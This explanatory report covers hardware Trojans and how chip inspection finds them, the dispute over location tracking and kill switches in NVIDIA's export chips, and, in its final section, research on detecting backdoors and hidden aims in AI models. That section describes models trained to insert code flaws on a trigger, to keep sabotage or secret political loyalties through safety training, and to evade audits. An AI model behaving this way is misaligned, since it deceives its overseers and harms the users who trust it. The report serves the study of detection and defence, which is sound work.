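On the other hand, a useful Trojan may need several changed cells, and inspectors need to find only one of them to detect the tampering. If they have a 50% chance of spotting each changed cell, they would detect a five-cell Trojan about 97% of the time. But this holds only if the chances are independent, and an attacker would not choose cells at random as Moos did.

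### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues suggested that better images might have revealed the three missed swaps. They published their images, and Dorschel and colleagues used them to check whether the microscope had caused the misses.

The researchers looked at the vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the dirt and noise. They then scored how closely the patterns matched for every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, with a score of 1 meaning that all the dots matched.

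The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nanometre library. The cells themselves are more alike in the newest library, so a better microscope would solve only part of the problem.

The new method found every swapped cell in the original test, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. Dorschel and colleagues did not repeat the search for added cells, so the false alarms below come only from the search for swapped cells.

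| Generation | Swaps missed, 2023 method | Swaps missed, new method | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, new method | Pairs with identical dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0 | 136 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 | 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0 | 343 | 91 | 5 |

The last column matters more than the perfect score because, in every library, some cells with different functions looked identical or nearly identical in the images. The 65 nanometre library had no exact match, but its closest pair had a similarity score of 0.97. Most of these lookalikes do opposite things. For example, one cell might pass a signal on unchanged while the other reverses it.

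Dorschel and colleagues then tested how well their method caught deliberate swaps of such cells. It missed most of the swaps for the pairs with identical dots. In the 65 nanometre library, it also missed about half the swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs. The same method on the same images can therefore catch every random swap but very few of those a knowledgeable attacker would pick.

Their results apply to four anonymous libraries and one kind of image. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the cells that look alike, and electrical tests, which they did not try, might catch some swaps. They predict that cells will become even harder to distinguish in more advanced generations. This is plausible because tighter packing leaves less room for cells to differ, but the evidence comes from a single 28-nanometre library.

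Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers identify the lookalike cells in each library once and leave them out of their designs. Someone at the foundry could still swap in one of these cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The researchers tested this on a small 28 nanometre processor by banning the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. The processor's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. They also want foundries to design libraries in which no two cells have the same pattern of dots.

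This looks well worth doing for a designer that worries about its foundry, but a government buying finished chips can't do it itself and would have to persuade the designer to.

Other defences at the design stage are less certain. Wang and colleagues propose a layout with little spare room for extra circuits, combined with logic that works correctly only after a trusted party loads a secret key into the finished chip. Without the key, the foundry can't fully understand what it is making. But *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers tried to protect 7 nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

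### Changes that barely show

Two kinds of Trojan that need no swapped cells mark the limits of inspection.

In 2013, Becker and colleagues described a Trojan that changes only the doping of a few transistors, meaning the traces of other elements added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The wiring and the shapes of the cells stay the same, so the chip looks normal in most images. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes if inspectors strip the chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors. Imaging this layer can require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring. Dubrova and colleagues think the method is possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large, advanced chips.

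The other is A2, a very small analog circuit that researchers presented in 2016. Analog circuits work with gradually changing voltages rather than only ones and zeros. A2 draws so little power that measurements of the whole chip are unlikely to reveal it.

Parvin, Goli and colleagues, in *LAT-UP* (2023), found in simulations that laser imaging could expose both kinds without destroying the chip. Inspectors would compare the scan with a clean design, so they would not need a clean chip. The researchers expect a slight change to a transistor's length to be harder to detect on a real device.

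Within a few years, inspectors found ways to detect both kinds of Trojan, but they need to know what to look for and accept a much slower examination.

### From one square millimetre to an AI chip

Puschner and colleagues examined slightly under one square millimetre of their 28 nanometre chip. The H200's main piece of silicon, or die, measures 814 square millimetres, and TSMC makes it with a 4 nanometre-class process. At the speed of the 2023 test, one microscope would need about three and a half years of continuous work to photograph one layer of the H200's die. Smaller features also need sharper images, and if each pixel had to be half as wide, the work would take 14 years.

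False alarms would grow as well. If they occurred at the same rate per square millimetre as on the 28 nanometre chip, inspectors would have about 300,000 to check. Dorschel and colleagues' method would reduce that number, and faster microscopes designed for chips exist, so a well-funded state could do far better than a university team. Inspectors could also compare the 144 copies of the main computing block on the H200's die with each other, which should reveal a Trojan in one copy but not one present in all of them.

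The test also covered only part of a chip. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the dataset that Puschner and colleagues released, contains design data only for the standard-cell area. AI processors also have large blocks of built-in memory and analog circuits for fast connections, which inspectors would have to check in other ways.

An AI chip contains more than one piece of silicon. NVIDIA's B200, from the generation after the H200, has 208 billion transistors on two large dies. Eight stacks of memory sit beside them in the same package, and each stack has several memory dies on top of a base die that controls them. The package contains more than 70 dies from different companies, so inspectors would need layouts from each company. Stacking also hinders inspection methods that leave the chip intact, because a laser can't easily reach a die in the middle of a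 stack.

No published test comes close to this scale. The 2023 results are evidence that the comparison works on a small chip whose layout is available, but they can't provide a detection rate for an AI processor.

### When the designer is the suspect

Puschner, Dorschel and their colleagues all assumed that the design was clean when it left the designer. That assumption suits a company like NVIDIA, which wants to know whether a foundry made what it ordered. But if the Chinese government bought NVIDIA's chips, it would worry instead that NVIDIA had put a backdoor into the design. The layout would then include the backdoor, so a chip containing it would still match the layout.

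Binary equivalence had the same limit at the centre in Banbury, where it showed only that inspectors were reading the right code. But the British inspectors could then read that code. To inspect a chip in the same way, a buyer would need the design in a form that engineers can understand, and proof that the layout came from it. NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons not to give a foreign government the complete design of its best product, and American export rules would probably stop it from giving that design to China.

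Without the designer's files, inspectors could try to reconstruct the circuit from microscope images and work out what each part does. They would also find many harmless features that look suspicious. For example, designers often build in test connections that let engineers read a chip's internal state after manufacture. The same connections could give an outsider deep access, and the designer could deny having intended them as a backdoor.

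A buyer without the design files can still compare chips it ordered directly with others it bought anonymously in another country. A difference would suggest that someone had altered one group after the design was finished. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that the designer put in every chip.

### How many chips to open

Opening one chip is enough to check a batch only if the foundry made every chip in it from the same masks. Ashok and colleagues warn that a foundry could use a separate set of masks for a small part of a batch if the target were valuable enough to justify the cost.

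Let f be the share of altered chips, q the chance that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they open one, and n the number they open. For a random sample from a large batch:

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered and inspection always detects an alteration, opening 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If inspection detects an alteration only half the time, the chance falls to 78%, and inspectors would have to open about 600 chips to get back to 95%. The table shows the results for a sample of 300.

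| Share of chips altered | Perfect inspection | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The formula assumes that inspectors who miss a hidden circuit in one chip are no more likely to miss it in the next. This may be badly wrong. If the attacker swapped two cells that look identical in the images, inspectors would miss the swap in every chip they opened, and opening 3,000 chips would be no better than opening 300.

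At roughly $30,000 each, 300 AI chips would cost $9 million, and photographing them all at the speed of the 2023 test would take about 1,000 years of microscope time. So inspectors would probably have to examine a few chips closely and use quicker methods on the rest.

Sampling protects a buyer only if the altered chips could be in the sample. When the NSA intercepted routers on their way to Syria, it tampered with equipment for one customer. In a random sample from the factory or from another customer's order, f would have been zero, and opening more devices would not have helped. A buyer should therefore choose the sample itself from its own deliveries after they arrive.

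Even if a laboratory could inspect chips perfectly, testing a small order would be difficult because inspection destroys the chips. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 chips, 10 of which have been altered. If it opens 300 at random, it has about a 97% chance of finding at least one altered chip, but it destroys 30% of its order. If it finds nothing, it still has to protect the remaining chips from later tampering.

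### Trusted foundries

A state can also try to reduce its need to inspect chips by controlling who makes them. The US Department of Defense has run a Trusted Foundry programme since 2004, originally with IBM. The programme accredits companies that design, manufacture, package or test chips for sensitive uses, and checks their staff, premises and handling of designs. In the terms used earlier, it tries to lower p, the chance that a chip contains a hidden circuit, because it is so hard to raise d, the chance that an inspection finds one.

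Military orders are too small to pay for a leading-edge factory, so the American programme depends on commercial companies and their plans. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi state investment company. Three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nanometre chips, which left the programme's main foundry behind the generations that AI processors use. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence and intelligence.

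Producing chips domestically does not guarantee that they can be trusted. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of chip inspection by image analysis, notes that heavy investment in onshore manufacturing had not removed the problem of untrusted foundries. A single employee with access to the design files can swap a cell whether the factory is in Arizona or Taiwan. Security clearances and records of who changed each file make this riskier for the employee, and they cost far less than searching every chip with a microscope.

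Most buyers of AI chips can't choose a trusted foundry. A country that buys NVIDIA's chips has no say in which foundry makes them, and a country that built a trusted foundry would still need a designer it trusted. China is trying to develop both, although the best Chinese chips use more energy than NVIDIA's for the same work.

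## Location tracking and remote shut-off in AI chips

China is still short of leading-edge chips of its own, and many of its companies want NVIDIA's. In July 2025 the Chinese government accused NVIDIA of selling them chips that someone could locate and switch off from abroad. At the time, members of the US Congress were proposing to require location checks on exported chips, to stop smugglers from taking them to China. A Chinese buyer therefore had to consider both the hidden features NVIDIA might have added to a chip and the location checks American law might require.

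### Hidden and disclosed control

Location verification checks whether a chip is in or near the place its owner says it is. Like a remote shut-off, it is a backdoor only if the supplier hides it from the owner. Many people welcome being able to find or wipe a lost phone remotely. But David Reber, NVIDIA's security chief, argued in August 2025 that these phone features are no model for a kill switch in a chip, because they are optional and the user controls them.

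An owner who knows about a function can test it, plan for it or buy something else, but disclosure does not change who controls it. If a power company's chips need permission from a server in California to start, a government that can give orders to the server's operator can keep the chips from starting, even if the power company knows about the requirement.

A disclosed function can also make a hidden one harder to notice. To prove its location, a chip needs a secret key, firmware that uses the key and a connection to an outside party. Messages leaving a chip would normally alarm its owner, but an owner who has agreed to location checks expects them. Other parties may also take over the disclosed function, as an intruder did with the random number generator in Juniper's products.

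How well a buyer can protect itself from a remote shut-off depends on the chip's design. If the chip stops on command, the buyer can block the command by disconnecting the chip from outside networks. This doesn't work for a chip that needs a licence that expires, because disconnecting it prevents renewal and the chip stops when the licence runs out.

### Measuring distance by response time

The leading proposal for locating chips relies on how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took. The signature shows which chip answered, provided nobody else has the key.

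A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. It has to travel there and back, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server receives a chip's answer 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because indirect cable routes, network equipment and the chip itself all add delay.

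A regulator could check chips in Singapore by timing their replies to a server in the same city. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a message would take nearly 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China. It is harder to confirm that a chip in Bangkok, about 1,400 kilometres from the server, is outside China. Its reply takes at least 14 milliseconds, and if indirect routes and equipment delays double that to 28, the chip could be anywhere within 2,800 kilometres of the server, which includes parts of southern China. The regulator would need another server closer to Bangkok.

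*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, concluded that companies could add location checks through software alone and estimated the cost at under $1 million. The method is less precise than satellite positioning, but export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in.

A location check cannot identify the building a chip is in, who is using it or what it is computing. *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that a chip in a Singapore server might be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those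 chips could pass every location check. A chip that does not respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse, or in a secure building with no outside connection.

### What the CSET study found

The most detailed assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He said that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows how many remain hidden.

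Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million NVIDIA H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

The CSET researchers compared five kinds of check: visits by inspectors, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and response times. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and response-time checks met all four criteria, but response times can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to the CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

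The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine response-time checks with a small number of visits, which would be especially useful for following up suspicious results.

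That ranking looks solid, but it does not show how much smuggling either method would prevent. The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much the checks would deter smugglers, and that response-time checks have serious limitations. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues reasonably that even an imperfect check is useful if it makes evasion expensive enough.

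CSET's researchers propose initially letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria. This would help foreign customers that would rather admit an inspector than connect their chips to an American server.

### The H20 dispute

NVIDIA designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China after the United States restricted exports of the company's best chips. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales. In May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would have required advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export. These might include regular check-ins with a server.

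Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed.

In mid-July NVIDIA announced that Washington had promised to let H20 sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had restricted Micron's products two years earlier, summoned NVIDIA to explain the H20's backdoor risks and submit supporting documents. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report in which the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed that Nvidia's computing chips have location tracking" and could be shut off remotely.

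The regulator did not name the experts or publish any findings of its own. Its Chinese statement was also weaker than that translation, because it said the experts had called the technology mature. That claim is close to what Foster had said in May, and it does not mean that the H20 contained a working tracker or shut-off.

The demand required NVIDIA to prove that something did not exist. The company could have let inspectors read its designs and firmware, but Britain had similar access to Huawei's and still did not clear the company. The day after the demand, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that NVIDIA needed to offer convincing proof to regain Chinese users' trust.

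NVIDIA immediately denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. Reber published a longer reply on 5 August, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He also argued that governments should not require such controls, so he was answering Washington as much as Beijing.

His main example was the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed and the US government announced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while still letting investigators decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and officials with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption but block the government's access. Few people bought devices containing the chip, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

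The comparison with Clipper supports NVIDIA's commercial argument better than its technical one, because customers rejected Clipper even though the government had disclosed its access function. But a Clipper key gave access to private conversations, while a response-time check shows only a chip's approximate location. Reber warned that attackers could take over a central control, and that danger is much greater with a remote shut-off than with a location check.

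NVIDIA persuaded the US government for a while, but it still lost most of its H20 sales. In August 2025 the government allowed exports of the chip in return for 15% of the revenue, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) describes. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it, especially for government work. H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

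Beijing has since let in some of the stronger H200 chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. This looks more like rationing to protect Chinese chipmakers than fear of a shut-off, though a government might accept that risk in a shopping app but not in its army.

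Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in the H20 or any other NVIDIA AI chip. In the 16 months after the summons, China had the chips, capable laboratories and a strong reason to publish any discovery, yet it published none. This is evidence against a backdoor that is easy to find, but much weaker evidence against one in the original design, which inspectors would struggle to recognise without NVIDIA's files.

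Reason quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly placed location trackers in chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China. The trackers were separate from the chips, so they do not support the accusation against NVIDIA. But they are unlikely to reassure a Chinese official who remembers what the NSA did to Cisco's routers.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own software

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act with longer deadlines. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main requirement, which would give the commerce secretary a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that reliably shows, as far as practicable, whether an exported chip has been diverted. The text covers exports to any foreign country, so it would apparently apply to H200s sold legally to China.

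The mechanism could be outside the chip. Inspections, company statements and response-time signals could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman complains that the bill calls for periodic inspections without making them random or short-notice.

The provision that supporters cite as a ban on kill switches only establishes that the bill does not require them. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes it, nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) Under this provision, NVIDIA could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law.

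In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster, who wants the bill to pass, is the only source for the conversation.

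NVIDIA's software makes his account believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional program that lets customers monitor their chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* cites a Reuters report that the program would estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers.

On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and that it already covered more than 100,000 chips. The company gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The announcement is the closest thing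 to a public answer to Foster, and it makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

NVIDIA's position on smuggling has changed too. In 2025 it played down the problem, saying that building big data centres with smuggled chips made no technical or economic sense (Marketplace, *Why would the US location track AI chips*, 2025). On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

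That day Scott, who chairs the committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act is one of three bills that lawmakers had been considering for it. Another would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Scott's was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

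### Technical claims and political ones

| Claim | Made by | Kind | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times can show that a chip is outside China | Supporters of the Act | Technical | Sound if a trusted server is close enough and the chip's key is safe |
| Location checks do not need a kill switch | Supporters of the Act | Technical | True |
| NVIDIA's chips have no backdoors | NVIDIA | Technical | Nobody has shown one, but outsiders cannot confirm there are none |
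| The H20 has tracking and a remote shut-off | Chinese regulator | Technical | No public evidence |
| Compulsory tracking would cost American companies foreign customers | NVIDIA and other critics | Commercial and political | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Washington could use control over chips as leverage | Beijing | Political | Members of Congress have proposed such control |

Supporters of export controls have the better technical case on location tracking, but their political case is weaker because it depends on foreign buyers believing that Congress will go no further than location tracking. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. Depending on how the licence worked, this could be a disclosed remote shut-off. Buyers today have to consider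 the laws that may apply during the chip's working life, and the present bill's wording about kill switches offers little protection against a later law.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, NVIDIA treats backdoors and tracking as the same problem because both may lead foreign customers to stop trusting its products. That makes sense for a company with sales to protect, but it blurs a technical difference, since a location check need not read data or stop a chip. NVIDIA undercut its own argument when, within a year, it changed Fleet Intelligence from an optional tool to a requirement for some customers. A wary buyer would fear this kind of change to a disclosed function.

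Beijing has produced no evidence for its accusation about the H20, and it has its own chipmakers to promote. Its fear of future American control over the chips is much better founded, because by the time China summoned NVIDIA, Foster had already announced his plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. China could reasonably cite that fear in refusing to use American chips in its most sensitive systems, without accusing NVIDIA of hiding anything.

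Buyers in countries such as Malaysia may have to accept location checks to get the chips, but they can negotiate over who runs the checks. The American think tank CNAS (2025) proposed software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. If the owner starts the check and can read the software's code, the regulator can learn the chip's approximate location without gaining the power to switch it off.

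## How well hidden behaviour in AI models can be detected

An owner who can read a program's code can check what it does with a chip's location. An inspector learns far less from reading an AI model's parameters. Existing malware scanners can look for malicious code in a model's files, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). But a backdoor in the parameters is a behaviour the model learned in training and shows only under a particular condition, called the trigger, such as an odd phrase, a subject or a type of user.

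Programmers write source code so that other people can follow it, and a check for a secret password appears in it as an explicit comparison. Training, not a programmer, sets a model's parameters by adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs, so no single line shows what the model will do when the trigger appears.

Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words they process. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

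Inspectors can do much more with an open-weight model than with a hosted one. They can run it as often as they like, record the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, and retrain a copy to see what changes. With a hosted model they can usually only send requests and read the answers.

### What the theory covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it, and it could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

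The paper has two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. One applies to any classifier when inspectors can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that leaves these inspectors no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures are hard to forge.

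The other result applies to inspectors who have all the parameters and the training data, but it covers only two fairly simple training methods. If the trainer follows the method faithfully except when choosing the random numbers that training starts from, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one. The weakness resembles the one in Dual EC, whose security depended on how someone had chosen two points.

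Like most modern cryptography, both results assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. If that assumption holds, no practical scanner can catch every backdoor in every classifier. But the theorem about inspectors with full access doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, and neither result implies that the backdoors people actually plant are hard to find.

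*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, the attacker cannot make its trigger too hard for a defender with equally many examples to learn. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, the defender can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Kaneko found no exception in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

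The proof offers a buyer less reassurance than it seems to, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a buyer with no reason for suspicion does not have. It also does not cover attackers who set the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. It therefore restricts an outsider who adds bad data to a training set much more than a supplier who controls the whole process.

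### Why retraining may not remove a backdoor

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the American AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. When it did, one kind of model inserted security flaws into the code it wrote, and another repeated a hostile phrase.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods. In some cases, the third method taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer while the backdoor remained.

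*Sleeper Agents* tested whether behaviour that the researchers had planted themselves survives safety training. It does not estimate how many commercial models have backdoors or prove that backdoors are impossible to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes more specialised training that targets a model's internal activity. This training improved removal in the models tested and did not require knowledge of the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* still calls complete removal unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing is left. A government that retrains a foreign open-weight model on its own data should not assume that this has removed any backdoor.

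### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much bad data it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They chose a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

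About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 or so documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

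The figure of 250 may not apply to other backdoors. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that sabotages code under specific circumstances may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment on a backdoor with a different harmless effect, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The number of examples needed stayed flat over a 20-fold range of model sizes, which is good evidence that it doesn't rise in proportion to the training data. However, the experiments did not cover the largest current models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model tested.

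### Audits for hidden aims

Researchers can measure d, the chance that an inspection finds what is there, by hiding something in a model and challenging people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which developers often use to score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. For example, the model would recommend films when nobody had asked for any.

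According to the United Nations University, four teams investigated a model with a hidden aim without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model, like a customer using a hosted model.

Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that people can't replay the game once they know the answer, and that there are hardly enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. The result may also depend on details of the training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later built a copy of the model with 70 billion parameters. Simple questioning techniques that had sometimes worked on the original failed on the copy. One internal signal became active when the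 copy exploited the scoring flaws, but the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the answer.

AI auditors make larger experiments possible. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

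The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than this tool, partly because the auditor had trouble telling useful signals from noise. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. On the easiest group of models, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the best tool.

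These rates could understate what today's inspectors would detect, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when the researchers used it. They could also overstate what a real inspection would detect, because the auditor was told that every model was hiding something and had ten guesses, which would be generous in a decision about whether to ban a product. The experiment included no clean models, so it did not measure how often the auditor would wrongly accuse one.

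Newer methods have done better on parts of the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour clearly and often when prompted to, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on weaker or rarer behaviour.

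Anthropic has also tested its own audits on versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when it came out in 2025. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher who had two hours and about 2,100 test conversations per model, generated and scored by an AI auditor, identified all five correctly. The AI auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because they obscured clear evidence that appeared in only a few of the thousands of conversations.

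This is an encouraging result on a large model, and the test included benign models. But the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection, and the auditor knew the company's systems well enough to test the models on realistic work. A foreign ministry would be looking for better-hidden behaviour and would know less about where to look.

### A loyalty that auditors missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a case closer to what such a ministry fears. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to take extreme actions that would help one particular politician. The models did this about 70% of the time under the intended conditions and almost never otherwise.

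Auditors who could only prompt the models detected none of the hidden behaviour. They still detected nothing when the researchers told them what conditions triggered it but not which politician the model favoured. Once they knew the politician's name, the best single technique worked 10 to 17% of the time, depending on the model. An automated auditor that held long conversations also couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals.

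Checking the training data did work. An AI monitor that rated samples of the data for suspicious content picked out poisoned examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. But most suppliers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so a buyer usually gets only the finished weights. A customer of a hosted model gets even less.

Lamerton and Roger's result applies only to questioning the models, because they did not test methods that read the models' internal activity. It is strong evidence against clearing a hosted model based on its answers alone.

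### Detectors that read internal activity

A model turns each request into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. A probe is a simple detector that reads one of these lists. If the list is h, and u is a fixed list of the same length that the inspectors worked out beforehand, the probe calculates:

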